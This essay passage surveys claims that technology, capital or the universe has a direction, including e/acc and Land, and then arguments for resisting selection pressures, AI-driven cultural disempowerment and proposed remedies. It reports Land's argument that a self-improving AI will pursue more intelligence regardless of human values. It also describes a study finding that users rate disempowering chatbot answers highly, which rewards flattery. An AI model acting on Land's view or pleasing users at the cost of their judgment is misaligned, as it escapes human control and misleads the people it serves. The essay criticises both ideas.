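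Hanson also has to explain why so much improved while he thinks selection was failing. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and now about one in 27 does. The share of adults who can read has risen from a minority to a majority. Some of this improvement came from technology, which Hanson exempts from his claim, but much of it depended on norms that people had to change together, such as sending girls to school or accepting vaccination. Large numbers of people also move to the rich countries whose culture he considers maladapted.

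Hanson can accept all of this, because by "maladaptive" he means that a culture will not last, however pleasant it is to live in. A society can enjoy long lives and good schools while it shrinks. But the improvements count against his claim that little besides differences in birth rates now selects among norms. Governments copy each other's vaccination programs and school systems because they can see the results, which is closer to Singh's subjective selection than to the disappearance of villages. Such selection favors what people want and can recognize, so it may miss harms that take a century to appear. People do now notice low birth rates, however. Many governments pay parents to have children, so far with modest results, and they can compare what each has tried.

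## The view that technology, capital or the universe has a direction people should follow

Hanson thinks culture has lost what kept it on course, and he wants people to steer it deliberately. Other writers think something larger than any culture already has a direction, and that people should go along with it or at least cannot expect to stop it. Kevin Kelly thinks this about technology, and Nick Land thinks it about capital. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun in 2022 to speed up technological and economic growth, think it about the universe.

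### Kelly's technium

Kelly helped launch *Wired* in the 1990s and was its first executive editor. His book *What Technology Wants* (2010) treats all technology as one self-reinforcing system, the technium. In a post of the same name on his blog, The Technium, he counts roads, factories, farmland and computer chips as parts of this system, along with laws, institutions and works of art. No part works alone, because factories need electricity, electricity needs mines and dams, and mines need machines from factories. At the book's launch (Kelly and Myers, 2010, *What Technology Wants*), he showed the audience his phone and said that it probably required about 1,000 other technologies to exist.

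Kelly uses "wants" to mean the technium's tendencies, like a plant's tendency to lean toward the light. He does not think the technium is conscious. The tendencies come from feedback loops. Cheap chips, for example, lead to more devices, and the demand for devices pays for factories that make chips even cheaper. He thinks millions of such loops will make the whole system lean in some directions more than others, whatever its users would prefer.

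Kelly's examples of wanting are of different kinds. A plant leans toward the light because plants that did so left more offspring, so the leaning has a selected function. He also describes a robot whose engineers gave it the goal of finding a socket and plugging itself in. When he stood in its way, it was clear to him that it would go around him to get power. But he says that a large machine "wants" to stall in certain conditions, and nobody designed or selected a machine for stalling. If a want is only a tendency, the technium may have wants in the way the stalling machine does, and that would give nobody a reason to help it.

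To find out what the technium wants, Kelly would ideally compare many civilizations on different planets. Since he has only one, he looks at how technology developed on continents that had little contact, at the direction he sees in the evolution of life, and at long-term trends in the technium itself. He concludes that technology tends to become more diverse, specialized, complex and widespread, to use energy more densely, to evolve faster, to give people more choices, and to become beautiful. As tools became more specialized, for example, the general-purpose hammer was followed by special hammers for many kinds of work. On energy density, he says that more energy flows each second through a gram of sunflower than through a gram of the sun, and more still through a gram of computer chip.

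Some of these claims are hard to check. Kelly writes that the technium has grown by about 1.5 percent a year for 1,000 years, without explaining what he measured. Growth at that rate would multiply it by about 2.9 million (1.015¹⁰⁰⁰). The figure cannot describe energy use. Kelly puts the technium's consumption at 16 terawatts, so 1,000 years ago it would have used about 5.5 megawatts, roughly what a town of 10,000 people might burn in firewood.

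He says people do not always have to do what technology wants, but they should begin by finding out what that is, so that they can work with these forces instead of against them. For example, someone who had known in 1960 that computers would keep getting faster and cheaper could have planned schools and political institutions accordingly.

Kelly also believes that people have a duty to increase the amount of technology in the world, because people alive today may have talents for which nobody has yet invented the tools. If Mozart had been born before the piano or Hitchcock before film, the world would have lost their work. This argument is about people, so one could accept it without believing that technology wants anything. Kelly adds that by embracing technology people can align themselves with a "long arc" that runs back to the Big Bang, but he values the arc because he thinks it leads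 to more choices.

In his view, technology does only slightly more good than harm. He thinks about half of what it produces is bad, but each invention also gives people a new choice, and this tips the balance. In 2010 he said that civilization needs to create only 0.1 percent more than it destroys each year. In *Protopia*, an essay from July 2026, he puts the figure at 1 percent, and he gives no measurement for either number. The difference matters because something that grows by 0.1 percent a year takes almost 700 years to double, compared with about 70 years at 1 percent.

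### Kelly's critics

Kelly's case depends heavily on his view of evolution. The biologist Jerry Coyne reviewed the book for The New York Times, and in *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010) he calls that view "unidirectional and teleological", and wrong. Fleas and tapeworms, for example, evolved to be simpler and lost important organs. If evolution has no drive toward complexity or beauty, technology cannot inherit one from it. Coyne reports that when the journalist Robert Krulwich told Kelly that most orthodox biologists see no inherent direction in evolution, Kelly replied that they were wrong.

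*Review Essay* (2010), a mostly admiring response, objects that nobody could test Kelly's core hypothesis. His list of trends shows why, because he says that technology becomes more complex but that many technologies will also get simpler, so a simple new tool would not count against him. Allowing for both outcomes makes the list a weak forecast, though the trends could still be real, which is a separate question about the history of invention.

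The critic Evgeny Morozov argues in The New Republic's *A Severe Maverick Complex* (2011) that if technology evolves as organisms do, Kelly should be able to identify the variation, selection and retention involved. Instead, he says, Kelly compares the two by their supposed results, such as complexity and progress, which biologists dispute. Morozov's example of the QWERTY keyboard is less convincing. He says it beat the better Dvorak layout because it came first and had influential backers, so economics, not evolution, explains its success. Some economists doubt that Dvorak is much better. Even if it is, selection favors whatever spreads, and a layout can spread because typists already know it. The example does count against assuming that survivors are the best designs, and Morozov is right that people who compare institutions to organisms are prone to assume this.

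Morozov's stronger objection is political. Kelly suggests that people could change their laws to suit the "ordained trajectories ahead". Morozov asks whether Facebook's changes to what counts as private are a trajectory that the law must accept or a company's attempt to make money. He also cites a 2007 estimate that about 50,000 people under 18 were mining cobalt, a metal used in phone batteries, in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia. An account of what technology wants leaves out who decided to buy that cobalt and who could decide otherwise. Counting the new choices that technology creates doesn't help either, because mobile phones also gave corrupt policemen in Kenya the choice of taking bribes in virtual currency, which are easier to hide.

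The Society Pages' *A Review of Kevin Kelly's What Technology Wants* (2012) also criticizes Kelly's use of averages. Life may improve on average while the people who assemble phones or live beside a factory suffer for it, and poor communities often do not know about the dangers near their homes. The review interprets Kelly's main recommendation as leaving technology alone. American Scientist similarly argued that anyone who believes technology has its own agenda will see little point in regulating it.

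As Joseph Reagle explains in his review, also called *What Technology Wants*, Kelly admires the way the Amish decide which technologies to accept, but thinks humanity as a whole cannot wait 50 or 100 years to see how an invention turns out for others. He wants people to try new things at once, keep assessing them and correct harm quickly. He also wants them to find the right use for each technology. He says spraying DDT over millions of acres of cotton was a terrible use of it, while spraying it around houses prevents malaria. A government would have to regulate DDT to enforce that distinction. But quick correction works only for harm that people notice in time and can undo, and lead paint, which the review in The Society Pages mentions, poisoned children for decades.

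### What Kelly now says about AI

In his book, Kelly considered three futures for complex technology and bet on the first, in which most technology would stay simple because simple things work. He thought the third, in which no one person could understand the most complex things people use every day, was only remotely possible. When Cooperman (2023) asked him in *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* whether he would still make the same bet, Kelly said he now thought the world was moving toward the third.

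Kelly has not concluded that AI is one force with one direction. He insists on speaking of "AIs" in the plural in his interview with Leyden, *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI*, because different systems will do different things and need different rules. He does not believe that AI will soon improve itself beyond human control, and he expects people to adopt it slowly because they will have to reorganize so much of their work. He hopes for many small AIs that assist people, but he is unsure whether a few companies or many people will control AI, and whether it will mostly assist workers or replace them. His theory of what technology wants evidently does not settle either question, although both are among the most important questions about technology.

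In *Swarm Intelligence* (The Technium, October 2026), Kelly imagines the world in 50 years. Countless AIs of different kinds depend on each other like the species of a coral reef, and together they form a superorganism that no company or government controls. He expects parasites, scams and sudden collapses, and notes that nobody yet has a practical way to assign blame for harm caused by many AIs interacting. He thinks people should manage the swarm as gardeners, using fences and permissions and cultivating the AIs that behave well. Gardeners select plants for their own purposes, so this role is closer to that of Dennett's pigeon breeder than to following a direction set by the AIs.

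In *Protopia*, Kelly predicts that AI will generate the greatest problems people have ever had. In the essay *Without a theory of intelligence*, he writes that developers are trying to align AI by unscientific trial and error, and may need a theory of how intelligence works before they can give AI values rather than rules. He argues that AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted work because the public would benefit. He does not appeal to his book's claim that the technium wants to copy.

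### Land's account of capital

Nick Land is a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick until the late 1990s. Like Kelly, he starts from feedback, but he doesn't try to reassure readers. A thermostat uses feedback to keep a room at the same temperature, while Land thinks feedback in capitalism amplifies change. Profits pay for machines and research, which bring in more profits, which pay for better machines, and nothing within the loop stops it.

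In his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", Nick Land describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. Much of this is deliberate science fiction, but it also contains an argument. Markets solve problems that no person could, such as how to feed a large city, by combining information in prices and moving money away from whatever fails. Land regards this as literal intelligence, and he expects the growth of capital and the development of AI to turn out to be the same process.

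Land calls humanity the temporary host of capital. He thinks capital uses people, although they believe they use it to get what they want. Wages get them to work, advertisements get them to buy, and some of the profit goes into machines that need fewer people. Their position is like that of plow horses, which farmers looked after until they bought tractors.

The ownership of capital could shift in a consistent direction without anyone intending it. Suppose two families each own capital worth 100, which earns 5 percent a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends three-fifths of its income, so its capital grows by only 2 percent a year. After a century the first family has about 13,150 and the second about 724, so the first owns roughly 95 percent of their combined capital. In practice heirs squander fortunes, governments tax them and wars destroy them. But where nothing interferes,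 those who reinvest more own a growing share of wealth, whether or not they think this is a good way to live.

Land rejects the objection that a process which ends by discarding people is a bad one, because he thinks people have no standard by which to judge it. In "Against Orthogonality" (2013), he attacks the idea, common among people who work on AI safety, that an intelligent system could have almost any final goal. He argues that everything animals now want for its own sake began as a means to something else. Hunger, for example, exists because eating kept animals alive. He concludes that an intelligence that can improve itself will come to want more intelligence, because more intelligence helps with everything. In his view, human values are an earlier product of the same history and have no authority over what comes next, so people who complain that they will lose their place are only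 stating which side they are on.

Even if Land is right about where values came from, his conclusion does not follow. A woman can learn that her love for her children began as a means of spreading genes without learning that she should stop caring about them. She may also see no reason to give way to something with different values merely because it is more intelligent. Land could answer that what she thinks will make no difference, but that is a prediction about who will win, and she could accept it and still think the outcome would be terrible.

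It is also doubtful that capital is a single agent. Firms try to ruin each other, which we wouldn't expect if they were parts of something with a single purpose. Land can reply that competing firms still move in the same direction, since any firm that wants to last has to reinvest. But people running for the same exit also move in the same direction, even though the crowd as a whole has no plan.

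### The founding text of effective accelerationism

In 2022 an anonymous writer who called himself Beff Jezos published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that summarize conversations among the movement's founders. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A footnote credits Land with having already described capitalism as a form of intelligence. Verdon and his collaborators are much more cheerful about it, and claim to derive it from physics. The points are in no strict order, but they amount to this argument:

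1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, i.e. energy that can do work, and turns more of it into entropy. Futures in which this happens are exponentially more likely. (The text attributes this to Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation.)
2. Living things do this well, and they do more of it by making copies of themselves. Evolution is therefore a special case of the first premise.
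3. Intelligence is a faster version of the same thing, because it lets living things recognize patterns that help them to get resources.
4. Firms and states are larger organisms made of people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources go to those that are useful to civilization as a whole. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too.
5. Such a system adapts best when it contains a lot of variety and competition. Central control reduces both.
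6. So the universe favors larger and smarter civilizations that capture more energy.
7. Therefore people should help to speed the process up.

The first six points are claims, true or false, about how things are, while the seventh is about what people should do. The argument gets from the first six to the seventh mainly by using the word "favors" in two senses. In physics, a favored state is only a more probable one, but in ordinary speech, someone who favors an outcome wants it. The text encourages the second reading when it says that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader's comment below the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes the point with a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because it is the will of the universe for her to die, so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. Even if the doctor is right about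 the nitrogen, that does not justify refusing treatment.

Even for someone who wants to obey the universe, the first four premises give no reason to prefer an AI company to its regulator. Verdon and his collaborators list states among the larger organisms that evolution has produced, and states make regulations. If the universe's direction justifies whatever evolution produces, it also justifies a law that slows AI research.

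Premise 5 is supposed to supply one. Part of its support is the familiar argument, close to Hayek's, that officials know too little about a complicated society to control it. The rest comes from a theorem by R. A. Fisher. In the text's summary, average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half the firms in an industry multiply their size by 1.0 each year and the other half by 1.2. The average factor is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. After a year the faster firms make up more of the industry, so the average has risen by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. If the factors are 0.6 and 1.6 instead, the average is again 1.1, but the variance is 0.25 and the rise is about 0.23.

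So variety speeds up selection, as long as firms keep their habits and conditions stay the same. But fitness here means only growth. If the fast-growing firms grow because they save money by dumping waste in a river, average fitness rises just as quickly. The theorem therefore doesn't support premise 4's claim that resources go to firms that are useful to civilization.

Elsewhere in the text, Verdon and his collaborators make a different argument, which does not depend on obeying anything. They write that life and intelligence are a very special state of matter, and that to maintain it people should spread beyond the solar system and make intelligence independent of biology. Someone who values intelligence can reasonably want it to survive, and the physics then matters only for working out how to achieve this. But she has to ask whether acceleration protects what she values, and may decide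 in a particular case that it does not.

Consciousness is such a case. The text speaks of carrying the "light of consciousness" to the stars in nonbiological form, and dismisses the fear that highly intelligent machines might have no experience. It claims that conscious minds would outcompete such "zombies", but gives no argument for this. If consciousness turns out to require a lot of resources and have little practical use, the competition that e/acc wants to speed up would eliminate it.

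### The movement since 2023

Verdon runs Extropic, which designs chips that use random fluctuations in their circuits to compute. The company presented its first hardware in October 2025 and planned a larger chip for 2026. It claimed, based on simulations, that such chips could run a small image-generating model on about one ten-thousandth of the energy that a graphics processor needs. Saving energy would conflict with Verdon's view that the universe aims at more entropy, unless people used the savings to do far more computing, which they probably would.

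The movement's conclusions have spread more widely than its claims about physics. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which calls for faster technological growth and lists Land and Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety, and that July his administration's AI plan promised to remove regulations that slow the industry, citing economic growth and competition with China. The plan's supporters did not need a theory of the universe to want fewer rules, and the same was probably true of many people who put "e/acc" in their profiles.

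### Three different wanters

The four questions from the opening section have different answers for each of the three views.

| | Kelly | Land | e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is under selection? | Particular technologies, but not the technium | Firms and owners of capital | Firms and states, but not the universe |
| Who benefits? | The technium, and people who gain choices | Capital | Civilization and intelligence, human or not |
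| Does anyone represent the reason? | No | Investors represent their own profit, not the growth of capital as a whole | Nobody did before the movement wrote it down |
| Does anyone endorse the result? | Kelly does, mainly because of what people gain | Land thinks it makes no difference | The movement's members do |

Land comes closest to naming a process of selection that would produce the direction he describes. Many owners and firms differ in how much they reinvest, and those that reinvest more come to control more. Kelly describes many competing technologies, but the trends he lists belong to the technium, which has no rivals. He also told the audience at his launch, as Kelly and Myers record, that very few kinds of technology go extinct. Technologies can still become more or less common, but so few extinctions would be strange if selection worked on tools as it does on animals.

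Premise 1 of the physics in e/acc applies to any matter with energy flowing through it, whether or not it reproduces, so it covers Dennett's stone rings as much as birds. It therefore doesn't describe selection, which enters the argument only with living things and then with firms and states. The text suggests increasing selection by creating an "archipelago" of small states that compete for members and money. Hanson discussed something similar as a remedy for cultural drift, but he wanted to correct a failure of selection, whereas the founders of e/acc think the process works well when people leave it alone.

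The three views attribute wants to different things (technology, capital and the universe), so they can lead to opposite advice. Suppose a country automates its factories and its people decide to work three days a week and spend the rest of their time with their families. Kelly could welcome this because people have more choices than before. By Land's account, the country's capital will move to places where owners and workers are less easily satisfied. A follower of e/acc would have to regard the extra time off as a waste of free energy.

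## The view that selection pressures should be resisted

Kelly, Land and the founders of e/acc each see a direction in some process of growth or competition, and none of them wants people to reverse it. Other writers agree that such processes are powerful, and conclude that people should resist them.

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued for resisting selection pressures in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". Some of his contemporaries hoped to base morality on evolution. Huxley replied that immoral feelings evolved just as moral ones did, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He added that "fittest" sounds like "best", but which organisms are fittest depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere became cold enough, the fittest plants there might be lichens. In his view, societies make ethical progress by "combating"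 the struggle for existence, with laws and customs that help as many people as possible to survive.

Dawkins (1976) ends the chapter on memes in *The Selfish Gene* with a similar appeal: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." The replicators are genes and memes. He is hopeful because people, unlike genes and memes, can look ahead and give up a small gain now to avoid a large loss later.

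### A trap that nobody wants

Foresight does not always help, because people may all see a bad outcome coming and still bring it about. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected fourteen kinds of examples of this in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch was an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* he stands for whatever fills the world with prisons and smokestacks.

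Alexander's argument considers people or organizations that compete for something, such as customers or land. At some point they can compete better by giving up something else they value. Those who do so pull ahead, and the others must follow or lose their place. Once everyone has done it, nobody is ahead any more, and what they valued is gone. The process can then repeat with another thing they value.

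One of his cases first appeared in a critique of libertarianism, which he republished on his blog, Slate Star Codex, as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. The waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so no farm makes a profit. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. Every farmer installs one, and each earns $700.

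A farmer called Steve gets tired of paying and disconnects his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he is $299 better off. He would gain the same $299 however many others had already disconnected theirs. But his waste also costs the other 999 farmers $1 each, so the lake as a whole loses $700 a month. If n farms run without a filter, each of them earns 1,000 − n dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − n.

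| Farms without a filter | Profit without a filter | Profit with a filter | Total profit on the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

The others see how well Steve is doing and copy him. By the time 400 have done so, Steve earns less than he did when everyone used a filter. At 700, a farm with a filter makes no money, so even a farmer who cares more about clean water than profit has to stop using the filter or close.

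Steve now proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact soon falls apart. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. In Alexander's story, the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't use a filter. A fine of $300 a month would be enough to deter cheating, since a farmer gains only $299 by it.

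None of the thousand farmers wants a lake where nobody makes money. "Moloch" is Alexander's name for the incentives that produce this outcome, and he says that talking about the system as an agent helps to show how unlike an agent it is. Land, by contrast, thinks that capital is literally intelligent. Alexander's most extreme example is an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who refuses the shocks or doesn't help with the killing. Every citizen, including the leaders, may hate this arrangement and still comply, because whoever stops first will be killed.

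Alexander lists four things that have kept real societies from losing everything they value. People often have resources to spare, so they can afford some art and leisure. There are physical limits to exploitation, since workers who never sleep produce little. Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. Finally, people coordinate through laws, customs and friendships. He expects technology to weaken the first three. A coffee plantation has to offer wages that its pickers will accept, but once a robot can do the picking, the owner has no business reason to care what the pickers want. (Joe Carlsmith and Beren Millidge disagree about whether competition really erodes values in this way.)

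Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that making them 95 percent selfish would be nearly enough for niceness to win. Suppose this means that a farmer values each dollar his neighbors lose at about 5 cents of his own money. The $999 that his waste costs them then counts for about $50, so he will still disconnect a filter that costs $300. To keep it running, he would have to value their money about 30 percent as much as his own. If the filter cost $50, 5 percent would be about enough. A little goodwill can also have more effect when it leads people to discipline each other, as when Mike's neighbors refuse to lend him a boat until he installs a filter. This works best where everyone can see who is cheating.

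### What has kept culture friendly to people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to AI. They think people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system rebelling, because firms, governments and individuals would each have good reasons to let AI do more. Their argument about culture begins with cultural selection.

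So far, every part of culture has depended on people. A recipe lasts only if somebody cooks it, and the same is true of a religion and the people who practice it. Kulveit and colleagues think this has kept culture broadly beneficial to people. Useful practices tend to spread because they help their followers thrive, while a practice that ruins its followers eventually dies out because too few of them remain. People also steer culture on purpose, for example by criticizing what they read or deciding what schools should teach.

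AI systems can increasingly make songs, pictures and stories, carry ideas from one person to another in conversation, and choose which videos to recommend or what to include in a news summary. They may come to exchange many more ideas among themselves. Earlier inventions such as the printing press also changed culture, but people still had to decide what to print.

As AI systems take over these roles, an idea can spread because it is easy for them to process and repeat, whatever its effect on people. This removes an old limit on harm. Suppose a cult treats its members so badly that each generation raises and recruits only half as many people as it contains. Starting with 1,000 members, it falls to 500, then 250, and soon disappears. Now suppose AI systems keep recommending the cult and bring in 1,000 new members every generation, regardless of its size. A cult with C members will then have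 0.5C + 1,000 in the next generation, so it will settle at 2,000. It still harms its members as much as before, but the harm no longer causes it to die out. The difference is partly one of degree, since a book can also win converts after its author's last followers have died, though it depends on people to keep printing it.

AI may also speed up cultural change. People learned slowly to be wary of spam and online propaganda. A system that invents and tests thousands of messages a day might find ways to exploit people's weaknesses faster than people learn to resist them. This would be dangerous even if human approval still determined which messages spread.

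In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the states where they live. In the worst case, AI systems make culture mainly for each other, and people neither understand nor benefit from it.

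Part of this argument relies on communities with very harmful customs failing and disappearing. Hanson has the opposite worry, that selection among cultures had become too weak long before AI. If he is right, culture has recently stayed friendly mostly because of the people who choose and criticize it, so it matters more who does the choosing.

There is still little evidence that AI has begun to change what spreads. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the reports became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make models from other companies behave like Sydney. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public writing. But people did much of the spreading,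 because they found Sydney fascinating, and AI companies now take steps to suppress such characters.

There is better evidence about what users approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people asked about their relationships. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

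Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind more often than to conversations in general. Developers use human ratings in training, so they may be selecting for behavior that pleases people in the moment but that some later regret. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person went on to do. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may also mean that many people simply like to leave decisions to someone else.

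### Memetic capture

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) builds on *Gradual Disempowerment* and proposes laws to address the cultural part of the problem that paper describes. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI gradually displaces the ways that communities produce, select, pass on and argue about culture, so that culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer tell whether it does. AI systems replace people in three roles: as makers of culture, as the ones who decide what others see, and as the companions with whom people work out what they believe.

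Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous of the three areas because the damage is hard to notice. People notice when they lose their jobs, and they may notice when their votes stop mattering. But culture shapes what people want, so if it changes for the worse, they may want the change. This is plausible, but it makes capture hard to diagnose, because people who say they are happy with a culture that AI systems have made may or may not be captured.

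Sahoo's first remedy is therefore an index that does not depend on people's opinions of their culture. It is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

I = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D, where the weights add up to 1.

P is the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans. S is the share of decisions about what people are shown that have meaningful human oversight. R is the share of social time that people spend with each other rather than with AI. D compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture. If P = 0.6, S = 0.3, R = 0.9 and D = 0.8, with equal weights, the index is 0.65. If any score fell by more than a set amount within a year, it would trigger an official review in which the companies would have to justify themselves.

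These scores measure how much people take part in culture, not how well it serves them. Suppose a woman who spends two hours a day with friends begins to spend another hour with an AI language tutor. Her R falls from 1 to 2/3, although she sees her friends as much as before. Another problem is that D doesn't change if human-made and AI-made culture both lose half their variety. Sahoo, who wants a legal minimum for D, recognizes this and says the minimum would then need recalibrating.

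The second remedy is citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, with guaranteed seats for groups such as Indigenous peoples and linguistic minorities. The assemblies would set the weights in the index and issue binding instructions on what AI may do in cultural life. For example, an assembly might require an AI companion to refer lonely users to human help, or forbid it from discouraging them from relying on relatives.

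The third remedy is for regulators to turn these instructions into rules for companies. Communities could refuse to let developers train AI on their cultural materials, human artists would receive a share of licensing revenue, and AI companions and tutors would have to disclose that they are AI. New kinds of cultural AI would need permission before release. The fourth remedy is an international body that would give more weight to cultural diversity than to wealth and could recommend pausing the release of risky products.

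Sahoo wants assemblies to act before capture distorts what their members want. That may already be difficult, since Sharma and colleagues report that ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users. Sahoo admits that organized interests could take over the assemblies, and that asking what a community values may fix in place a culture its members are still arguing about. If a community freely chose more AI, Sahoo would respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it, and calls this a tension without a clean solution.

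Kulveit and colleagues are less specific, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs them, and countries that reject it may grow stronger than those that accept it. They also think that aligning each AI system with its developers' intentions would not be enough. On Alexander's lake, for example, every farmer could have a perfectly obedient AI that advised him to disconnect his filter.

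### The power needed to resist

The King of the Lake solves the farmers' problem, but he can also exploit them, because people in a worse trap will accept worse treatment from whoever gets them out of it. Suppose Steve, as King, demands $600 a month from each of the other 999 farmers in return for enforcing the use of filters. He collects $599,400, and each of them keeps $100, which is still more than they would earn without him, since they would earn nothing.

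Alexander knows that coordination can turn into tyranny. He considers the argument that an absolute monarch can govern for the common good because he is free from competition, and replies that such a monarch may turn out to be a Stalin. Even a dictator also has to compete, since he must keep generals and officials loyal and fend off rivals. Alexander doubts that a single well-run country could protect itself for long, because outsiders would keep competing with it. He hopes instead for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress competition everywhere. If its makers got those values slightly wrong, no rival would be left to correct the mistake.

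Kulveit and colleagues raise the same concern about governments. A government that decides which AI-made films and messages people may see can protect them from manipulation, but it can also hide criticism of itself. It may need citizens' goodwill less than before if its revenue comes from AI companies rather than from people's wages. But if citizens get more direct control over the government, whatever distorts the culture will distort the government too.

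A regulator can also fail without being a tyrant. Alexander's real-life example of the lake problem is the cod fishery off Newfoundland, which he thinks strict quotas could have saved. But Canada had already limited the catch since the 1970s. Its scientists overestimated the number of fish, and ministers were reluctant to put people out of work. In 1992 the government had to close the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

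These are good reasons to fear a power that can suppress all competition, but many traps can be escaped with much less power. A fine for one offense does not give the king control over what the farmers eat or whom they marry. Alexander's FAQ mentions the ozone layer as another problem that nobody can solve alone. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have stopped producing nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government. The treaty restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so they had little to gain by refusing to join. Culture would be harder to protect in this way, because governments are unlikely to agree on a list of harmful ideas as they did on a list of chemicals.

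### Resisters whom selection produced

Another objection is that people who resist selection are themselves among its products. The Spectator raised this within days of Huxley's lecture, arguing that evolution is as much at work in moral laws as in the beak of a falcon. It added that by "combating" Huxley meant "modifying", a word he had also used. The philosopher John Dewey developed the point in *Evolution and Ethics*, an 1898 article. Huxley had by then compared society to a garden that people maintain against nature. Dewey answered that a gardener uses one part of nature, such as water from a stream, to change another, and so doesn't fight nature as a whole. He also thought that in a society where people depend on each other, kindness can help a person succeed.

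Huxley could accept most of this, since he had said that good and bad feelings both evolved. But the objection does show that people cannot judge selection from outside it. Dawkins's rebels are in the same position if, as Dennett thought, people judge new ideas largely by older ones they picked up. A woman may leave a cult because she remembers what her grandmother taught her about kindness, and that teaching is as much a part of culture as the cult is. This does not give her a reason to stay, because if selection produced both the cult and her objection to it, being a product of selection cannot count in the cult's favor.

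The objection has more force as a practical warning, because selection still acts on the people who resist. Campaigns against manipulative AI need money and attention, and the most alarming campaigns may get the most of both, perhaps with help from AI. If several farmers want to be King of the Lake, the winner may be the one who is best at making threats, regardless of what he knows about clean water. The farmers would do better to hire an inspector on a fixed wage and agree in advance that he will lose the job if the lake gets dirty.

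## Whether the direction of technology is fixed

Anyone who wants people to go along with technology, as Kelly and the founders of e/acc do, assumes that it is heading in a particular direction. Asking for people's support would be pointless if nothing could change that direction. If people can change it, anyone who recommends one direction has to show that it is better than the others.

People might also be able to change when a technology arrives but not whether it does. That would be a smaller choice, but it would still matter. Even if a cure is certain to come, a patient whose disease will kill her in 2035 cares whether it comes in 2034 or 2040.

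### England's equation

The physical argument for a fixed direction relies on Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a collection of particles that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature while something outside it, such as light or shaking, does work on it. The particles start in state I. Which of two later states, II or III, are they more likely to be in after a given time? The answer has this form:

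ln [P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = ΔC + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

P is the probability of getting from one state to another in the time allowed, and each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. If the right-hand side is greater than zero, II is more likely. The terms are:

- C is closeness to thermal equilibrium, the condition the particles would settle into if the disturbance stopped. An outcome closer to equilibrium is more likely.
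- R is ease of reversal, i.e. the logarithm of the probability that the whole change would run backward. Surprisingly, an outcome that is easier to reverse is more likely, other things being equal. Low barriers speed up movement in both directions, so R mostly reflects how easy the outcome is to reach.
- Ψ is the average work that the outside force does on the particles along the way and that they give off as heat, divided by the temperature.
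- Φ is a correction for fluctuations. It is larger when some routes to the outcome dissipate much more than others, and it makes the outcome less likely.

These terms are from the published version, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2016), as explained in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay on the physics behind e/acc. The 2014 preprint divides them slightly differently, with a first term that depends only on how many microscopic arrangements belong to each outcome and a third that covers all the heat given off, including heat the particles release by falling to a lower energy.

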